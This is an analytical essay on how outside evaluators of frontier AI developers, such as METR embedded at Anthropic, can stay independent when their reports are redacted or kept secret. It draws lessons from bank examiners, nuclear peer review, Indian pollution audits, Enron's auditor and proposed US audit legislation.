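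Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called its findings serious, but declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White did not go through the redactions individually, but justified them all on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

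Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He restated White's objection as an objection to public disclosure. White had not limited it that way, but Byrne's version left Anthropic room to agree, since a committee that keeps a report confidential does not speed up anyone's research. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly replied.

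Anthropic could still object to a confidential copy. The committee has eleven members from three parties, plus staff, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. An evaluator that leaked would lose its access and probably its reputation, whereas a politician might feel obliged to tell voters about something alarming. But Anthropic has already given six people from METR access close to that of its own risk team, and letting a few members of Parliament read one report looks like a smaller risk. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having them read it in a supervised room, without taking copies.

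With the full report, the committee could see how METR reasoned and ask a scientific adviser whether the reasoning was sound. But it would not have the underlying data, and because the people who did have the data disagreed about what it meant, the committee might end up no more certain than METR. It also could not show the report to its constituents, so they would receive a second verdict based on evidence they could not see, this time from people they had elected.

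The committee had difficulty because it wanted to judge the risks to Britain, while METR had estimated the speed of Anthropic's research. Byrne did not question METR's honesty or competence in the letter. A party that relies on an evaluation and helps to commission it can ask for its own question to be included, require a confidential copy of the full report as a condition, or object when the developer drops part of the work. This committee had no part in the agreement between METR and Anthropic, so when it read the report it could only ask Anthropic for help.

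Britain's evaluator was not an easy alternative. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, and some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the most capable models. Even with access to the model, government testers would have learned what it could do but not how quickly Anthropic was building the next one.

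The US Congress has more power over an American company. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepts them if the alternative was no report at all. Those two positions are in some tension, because a company that expects Congress to demand whatever it shows METR may show METR less. It would gain little by doing so if the subpoena covered the company's own records, which exist whether or not METR has read them.

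## How well has private assessment worked for banks and nuclear plants?

Experts examine American banks and nuclear plants in detail, but depositors and people who live near the plants aren't allowed to read what they find. This puts them in much the same position as Byrne's committee. Both arrangements have lasted for decades, so they offer a longer record than anything in AI. Anthropic has also cited examiners who work inside banks as a model for its own evaluators.

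### What bank examiners see, and who reads their ratings

Federal and state agencies share the work of examining banks, and a bank cannot refuse to let examiners in. The Federal Reserve combines scheduled examinations with continuous monitoring, in which supervisors meet senior managers and read internal risk reports. A dedicated team follows each banking group with $100 billion or more in assets. Some examinations have the same scope at several groups so that supervisors can compare the groups.

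When examiners find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't improve, regulators can negotiate a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding. As a stronger measure, they can impose a binding order, which they normally publish.

Examiners summarize their judgment of a bank in a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay depositors who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners score each from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They also choose a composite score on the same scale, which need not be the average of the six.

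The bank's directors and senior managers learn its CAMELS rating. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors if a bank fails, also sees the rating and considers it when setting the bank's premiums. Hardly anyone else may see it. In 2005, after insurers that cover bank directors against lawsuits asked for CAMELS ratings, the agencies reminded banks that sharing them was illegal.

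Regulators keep the ratings secret partly because publishing a bad one could itself cause the bank to fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and holds $20 in cash and $90 in long-term bonds, which would fetch only 85% of their value in a hurried sale. It can pay the first $20 of withdrawals from cash. To pay more, it must sell bonds at a loss, and once withdrawals pass about $77, those losses have used up the $10 by which its assets exceeded its debts. A depositor who expects others to leave therefore has good reason to leave first, and a published rating of 4 would create that expectation in everyone at once. Regulators also want bankers to be candid, because examiners depend on internal documents and frank conversations. Bankers would presumably offer less of both if the results might be made public.

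However, examiners' inside knowledge of a bank becomes outdated quickly. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model built on banks' financial reports. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted the bank's survival better than the rating did.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion the day before, after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. They had not seen the bank's 31 open supervisory findings, 12 of which required immediate attention. The bank had three times as many open findings as the average for similar banks, according to the credit union association CCUL.

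The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, shows how slowly the supervisors' concerns turned into action:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors rated the bank 2 overall and 1, the best score, for liquidity |
| November 2021 | They issued six findings on liquidity, and considered rating governance deficient but decided they lacked support for it |
| May 2022 | They found material weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
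| August 2022 | They lowered the overall rating to 3 and liquidity to 2, leaving sensitivity to market risk at 2 |
| December 2022 | They warned senior Federal Reserve staff that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | The bank failed while a memorandum of understanding was still in draft |

The supervisors had legal powers that no AI evaluator has, but they hesitated to use them. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one. They were also reluctant to overturn a rating that colleagues had given a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve had approved a team of 20 for the bank, but only 15 people were in place in December 2022. The Federal Reserve's total supervision staff had shrunk by 3% since 2016, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

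A second layer of oversight did not help. The Federal Reserve Board grades the regional reserve banks on their supervision, and for 2022 it gave the San Francisco Fed's large-bank program its top grade, "Strong". Board staff also take part in rating the large banks, so they were partly grading their own decisions.

Publishing Silicon Valley Bank's CAMELS rating might not have protected depositors, because supervisors rated the bank's liquidity as strong until August 2022. Publishing the individual findings would have been more useful, although more than a third of those still open concerned computer systems and data, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, which caused the bank to fail. The bank's public accounts already showed large unrealized losses on its bonds. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and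 did not do enough about those they identified. Secrecy contributed because nobody outside could ask why a serious finding had been open for sixteen months.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on AI developers' decisions.

Much of the secrecy ended when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters and examination results, and its inspector general carried out a separate review. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends, among other things, guidance directing supervisors to assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. An AI contract could similarly let the evaluator publish withheld material after a serious incident.

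### When regulators published stress tests

American regulators do publish some of what they learn about banks. In a stress test, they estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, they published the results for each of the 19 largest bank holding companies by name. Ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, but no bank run followed.

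Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, compared the banks' share prices around the announcements with the prices that wider market movements would have predicted. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than investors seemed to expect did worse when the results came out. The three economists think the information helped quell the panic.

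In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) also looked at later tests. They found that prices and trading volumes moved more than usual when results were disclosed, especially for riskier banks. They found no evidence that disclosure led investors to stop doing their own research, which is one theoretical objection to publishing.

Studies like these can show that investors learned something from the 2009 stress tests, but not whether the panic would have ended without them. The government had also promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, so a bank with a bad result had a source of capital that a bank with a bad CAMELS rating might not have.

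Europe's experience was worse. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. But the European Banking Authority had published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of government debt. Analysts who thought the official scenario was too mild could use these figures to try a harsher one, which they could not have done if the authority had published only whether each bank passed.

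Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test might well have missed the problem, because the severe scenarios used at the time assumed falling interest rates.

### Peer review among nuclear plants

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. INPO works alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plants fund and oversee INPO, but they also gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on any of them, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

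About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends a couple of weeks at a site watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Between visits, it collects data ranging from the performance of single components to the number of recent events, as Jeff Place of INPO explains in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A plant with three reactors can use the data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

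The public does not see INPO's evaluations or ratings. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. The NRC has more access than the public. The two members of Congress who requested the review published as GAO (1991) noted that INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's own work.

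Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's influence mainly to the utilities' chief executives. They must attend a meeting where INPO discusses its plant evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. Chief executives who understand the business can embarrass a peer more effectively than most people can, and they can do it without public disclosure.

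The executives' companies also have money at stake in each other's plants, because under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor operator may have to contribute after a serious accident at any plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, describes the plants as each other's insurers and thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves and considers INPO's ratings, which the public never sees, when it sets premiums.

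Private pressure has not always been enough without federal authority, whose role Claims Journal plays down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes INPO's long and unsuccessful effort to get the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the company's board about its management, and the chief executive soon left.

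### Better performance, and a hole in a reactor

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980, and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Plants that rarely shut down unexpectedly also tend to be safe, though not always. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, also reports gains in worker and public safety over the previous twenty years. NEI gives INPO some of the credit, along with the NRC and the utilities' own safety culture.

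Nobody can say how much INPO contributed to the improvement in nuclear plants' performance, because it covered every plant and left no comparison group. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, which did not require any change in peer review.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked fitting and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, during which INPO regularly reviewed the plant and NRC inspectors worked permanently on site.

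The NRC had already warned operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that workers could inspect the fittings, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made that decision largely to limit the cost to the owner, FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

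Even an evaluator permanently on site at an AI company could fail in the same way if it relies on the company's account of a part of the system that nobody has inspected. The nuclear industry could at least share the lesson with every plant. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) is public, although individual plants' ratings are still private.

### Are AI evaluators like resident bank examiners?

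Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that embedded evaluation "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic repeated the comparison in October when it let in METR's team.

The daily work of a bank regulator looks similar to METR's. Both can read internal documents, return to a question weeks later, and watch a problem develop between formal reports. But as Gyges objects, a bank regulator works for the government and a bank cannot opt out. Anthropic can end METR's access, and it decides whether a passage falls within the categories of information it may redact.

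Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35. Six of them are inside Anthropic. The team supervising Silicon Valley Bank when it failed was more than twice that size and was still short-staffed.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its conclusions, while an examiner who revealed a CAMELS rating would be breaking the law. But examiners can stay silent because they, or their superiors, can make the bank change. METR has to rely much more on other people reading its findings and acting on them, so each redaction harms its work more than secrecy harms an examiner's. Gyges goes further and calls the comparison a malicious lie. That seems too strong for a sentence that offers banking as a precedent for access, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that METR has a regulator's authority.

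Several conditions helped to make secrecy workable in the older industries, and AI evaluation had few of them in late 2026:

| Condition | Banks | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator can order changes | Yes | Yes | No US agency has comparable powers |
| A party with money at stake sees the rating | The FDIC | The mutual insurer | None is known to |
| Inspectors keep coming back | Yes, almost continuously at large banks | Yes, about every two years | At Anthropic, while OpenAI's pilots are temporary |
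| Inspectors know what usually goes wrong | Mostly | Mostly | For some security flaws, but hardly for loss of control |
| Companies learn from each other's results | A little | In detail | A little |

The second condition may be the hardest to create. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to buy only from developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that stood to lose money would have a reason to demand the full report and would be large enough to insist on it. The FDIC can also compare CAMELS ratings across banks, but Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make AI evaluations difficult to compare.

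AI developers would find it difficult to copy the nuclear industry's habit of sharing results because they compete on the methods an evaluator sees, while utilities seldom lose customers to each other over how they run a reactor. Even in the nuclear industry, several start-ups were balking at joining INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

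The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret applies poorly to AI, because panicking depositors weaken a bank but customers who cancel their subscriptions don't make a model more dangerous. Most depositors also don't need to know their bank's rating, since the FDIC insures them up to $250,000. Nobody has promised similar protection to the people who would suffer if an evaluator wrongly vouched for an AI system. Better reasons for secrecy in AI are that it encourages candor and protects dangerous details.

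In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which could supply some of the missing authority. Anthropic has also set a December 15 target for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had secure funding and full access, and did not depend on the bank's goodwill, but they still had no agreement in force when the bank failed. A law for AI would therefore also need to specify who must act on a serious finding, and by when.

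## What keeps an evaluator honest when few can check its work?

Most evaluators of AI need something from the company they evaluate, unlike Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who were slow but did not need the bank's goodwill. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, may pay it, and decides whether it gets access next year. It may also want to hire some of the evaluator's staff. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may give the developer the benefit of the doubt too often.

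Secrecy strengthens pressures that financial auditors also face. A developer that has worked with several evaluators knows which was easiest to satisfy, while outsiders see only similar-looking reports. An underpaid evaluator can skip tests without anyone noticing. If a developer ends an evaluator's access after a harsh report, it can blame security or a lack of staff time, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the evaluator from giving its own account. The people who might hire an individual evaluator also saw how hard that person pushed.

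A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the chance of exposure matters so much. Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $2 million of further work, and exposure would cost it $20 million in lost business. Leniency then pays whenever:

chance of exposure × $20 million < $2 million

That is, leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. The chance may well be higher than that when critics can read the evidence, but it may be close to zero when only the developer can. A reformer can reduce the reward for leniency by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator, or can raise the chance of exposure by having someone repeat part of the work. An experiment in India used both methods.

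### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory in the category the experiment studied hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator.

The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would usually cost to take the measurements and have a laboratory analyze them, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements.

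Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
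- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not audit factories of this kind themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

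Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of factories still audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An invented reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a much lower one.

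Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

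About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other factories, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues think owners cleaned up because they expected the regulator to get accurate figures. The owners had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment.

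The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories got them all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. A factory could still pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeated the measurements. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win more business. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring has to skimp on measurement, no matter who chose it.

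### What AI companies could copy

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into it, and someone other than the developer could set each evaluator's fee in advance. Even without a fund, evaluators could publish their fees and hours. In Gujarat, audit prices were a sign of trouble before anyone repeated a measurement. A developer that paid $100,000 for the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more would raise the same suspicion.

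Random assignment is harder because it needs many interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organizations have evaluated a frontier developer from the inside. Each new evaluator also has to learn the company's systems and is another potential source of leaks. A public body could instead pick the evaluator from a short list and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest. This would still prevent the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

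Repeat checks suit some findings much better than others. A second team could reread a sample of documents or transcripts, or rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests if the developer had kept the exact version of the model and the surrounding software. But no instrument can check METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research, and two careful teams might honestly disagree about it. Paying evaluators for agreement on a question like that would reward them for guessing the second team's answer.

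### Enron and the rating agencies

A reader of Buck Shlegeris's essay on third-party risk assessment compared AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Shlegeris agreed that the tension between access and honesty was concerning. He added that his organization, Redwood Research, did not depend much on official relationships with developers, so it could survive losing them.

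Enron, a Texas energy company, used outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

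Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could have afforded to lose it, but the partners who handled the account had much more at stake. A large evaluator can therefore lack independence even when each client supplies little of its revenue, if the people writing the report owe their positions to one of those clients.

Fear of exposure did not keep Andersen honest either. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business. In the earlier calculation, the loss from exposure was enormous, but the partners presumably thought the chance of it was tiny.

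Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that looked for the effects. Griffin and Tang compared two teams in one agency that judged the same complex securities, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the one closer to the business. The difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomized experiment, but both fit what happened in Gujarat.

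Issuers can also practice *ratings shopping*, which means approaching several agencies and using the most favorable. This does damage even if every agency is honest. Take the sound evaluator from the earlier Bayesian example, which mistakenly passes 20% of risky systems and whose pass lowers the chance of risk from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that a developer can consult up to three such evaluators, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publish any pass it gets. Then:

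chance that a risky system gets at least one pass = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

chance of risk after a published pass ≈ 5.1%

If a developer commissions several evaluations and publishes only a pass, the risk that the system is unsafe despite that pass can more than double, even if no evaluator favors the developer. Commissioning several full evaluations would reveal the developer's secrets to each evaluator. The developer could instead ask several evaluators how they would approach the job, then hire the one with the least demanding plan. In 2008 the New York attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront. An agency paid in advance loses less by giving a poor rating, but the issuer can still go elsewhere next time.

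### The safeguards of 2026

Evaluators and developers have adopted several protections against these pressures. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity removes an obvious pressure, since a shareholder loses money when a report alarms investors. But an evaluator who hopes to join the developer may expect equity later.

An evaluator that works without pay, as Transluce does at OpenAI, loses no income if it offends the developer. The free tokens that METR used for its November assessment of Anthropic were closer to materials than to a fee. However, only organizations with generous donors can afford to work for nothing. Donors can have interests too, particularly if their wealth comes from AI companies, and readers can't take those interests into account unless they know who the donors are.

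METR's $71 million in funding commitments should let it survive a break with any one developer, but money can't replace the access it would lose. Without access to Anthropic, for example, METR could no longer say much about the company's unreleased models.

An evaluator's right to disclose the constraints it worked under addresses that problem better than the money does. METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of its four-company report, saying that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A developer that expects such a statement has to weigh the embarrassment of a redaction against its benefit. But the statement covers only what the developer removed, not criticism that the evaluator left out to preserve good relations.

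None of these measures deals properly with job offers, such as the one from Anthropic that a member of METR's November team turned down. Developers could promise not to hire anyone who had evaluated them within the past year or two. But people with these skills are scarce, and some would avoid evaluation work if it limited their other job options.

### METR's dissent in May 2026

METR has shown that an evaluator under these pressures can criticize a developer publicly. In its May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic saw METR's list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. It could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

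Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so the survey could hardly show that the risk was very low. METR also objected that employees could tell from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic was using it to decide whether to apply a stricter safety level.

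Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to ask for clarification, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. Readers of Anthropic's public report could not have found it, because METR learned of it from private correspondence.

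METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it warned that employees might feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in a private conversation. An evaluator that shows its draft to the developer is in a similar position. The developer will probably question the alarming sentences more than the reassuring ones, and the evaluator may soften some of the alarming ones at each review.

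The review shows that a veto does not always prevent serious criticism. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have left a noticeable gap and been less useful for hiding bad news.

METR's published dissent does not show that it would maintain a disagreement when more was at stake. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, although it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. It rated none of its disagreements "critical", the category for problems serious enough to change the main conclusion. The model was already on sale, so Anthropic did not have to delay or withdraw anything. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to release could cost a developer a great deal of money, and nobody has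 seen how METR and a developer would behave then. One dissent is also weak evidence of how often METR lets smaller problems pass.

### Accenture

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic brought in for embedded evaluation, has some advantages over a nonprofit. It can assign far more people to a project than METR employs, and it has long handled clients' secrets. The $1 billion it expects to invest over five years is small relative to its annual revenue of around $70 billion.

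Accenture's size is not much of a guarantee of honesty, since Enron was a smaller part of Andersen's business than one might expect from the outcome. (Accenture was once Andersen's sister firm, Andersen Consulting, but the two separated before Enron collapsed.) Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help corporations adopt Claude and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Reporting that Claude was dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

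A central fund would not remove this conflict, because the money at stake comes from Accenture's other customers. Duflo and colleagues note that after Enron, American law restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. An AI evaluator could accept a similar restriction, or at least publish how much it earns from work connected to the developer. Until Accenture does either, outsiders have good reason to give its favorable verdicts less weight than the same verdicts from METR.

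### Who should appoint evaluators

The market for evaluators is about to grow quickly. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves. In September, the advocacy group ARI and a coalition of other organizations had asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

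Bills before Congress differ over who would choose the evaluator and who would check its competence. Gujarat's two systems are included for comparison:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How anyone checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Certification every two years, with little checking of the work |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A lottery | A central fund | Colleges repeat 20% of readings |
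| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Presumably the government | Ordinary oversight of a public agency |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer | The developer may | A license for those who assess the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer | The developer may | Evaluators certify themselves |

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would go furthest in taking the choice away from developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. They would not need a developer's business or permission. They could still be slow to criticize, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were, and a government that wants its country's companies to win might not welcome bad news about them. The evaluators might also leave for better-paid jobs at the companies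 they evaluated.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, let developers choose their own evaluators. Each year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to check whether it was following its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two original sponsors, has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues say the new version still relies on verification organizations.

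Fixing the payment in advance removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be. Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, and 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. A license will do more if the licensing body regularly examines the evaluators' work, which takes money and expert staff. According to LawAI's commentary, a related proposal called GAAIA would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would run the audit system.

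Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require less of evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Auditors in Gujarat competed in much the same way before the experiment.

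Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft translated the company's existing policy ideas and did not include everything it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defense in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is unpersuaded, because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept.

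The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensing private evaluators instead of having CAISI run all the tests, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Several organizations competing to invent them might well do better than one agency. But they will compete on quality only if whoever chooses them wants quality, and developers may not. A law could combine the two approaches by having CAISI license private evaluators, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a levy.

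### Checking the evaluator in confidence

Even an evaluator appointed in this way could do poor work without outsiders noticing. A second reviewer could privately examine the evaluator's notes and evidence, without repeating the whole evaluation, and publish its opinion on whether the evidence supported the verdict. If it picked 20% of evaluations at random, an evaluator that was lenient in five of them would have a 67% chance of having at least one of those five reviewed. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure per report would make leniency unprofitable, if the reviewer reliably recognized it.

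American accounting has had something like this since 2002, when Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act put the auditors of public companies under a private, nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The board inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year. It publishes part of its findings but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified for it.

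A second reviewer would be of little use if the developer chose it, or if it had the same reasons as the first to be lenient. An organization like Redwood Research, which can work without official access, might be a better candidate than a direct competitor of the evaluator. Developers would object to more people seeing their secrets, but the reviewer could work on their premises and look only at the sampled material.

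Reviewers also need safeguards for when their staff leave to work for the companies they review. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after it obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists through former board employees it had hired.

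## Does each outside party need its own evaluator?

A government, a rival developer and an insurer could all rely on the same evaluator. This would be cheap, and the developer being evaluated would have to open its records to only one outside body. But each party has its own reasons to doubt the evaluator. A British minister may wonder whether an American evaluator puts American interests first, and a rival may doubt that an evaluator that needs Anthropic's goodwill would report that Anthropic had broken a promise. A confidential check of the evaluator's work would help only if the party with doubts trusted whoever did the checking.

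The parties could divide the work in at least five ways:

| Design | Whom each party has to trust | Cost | How it tends to fail |
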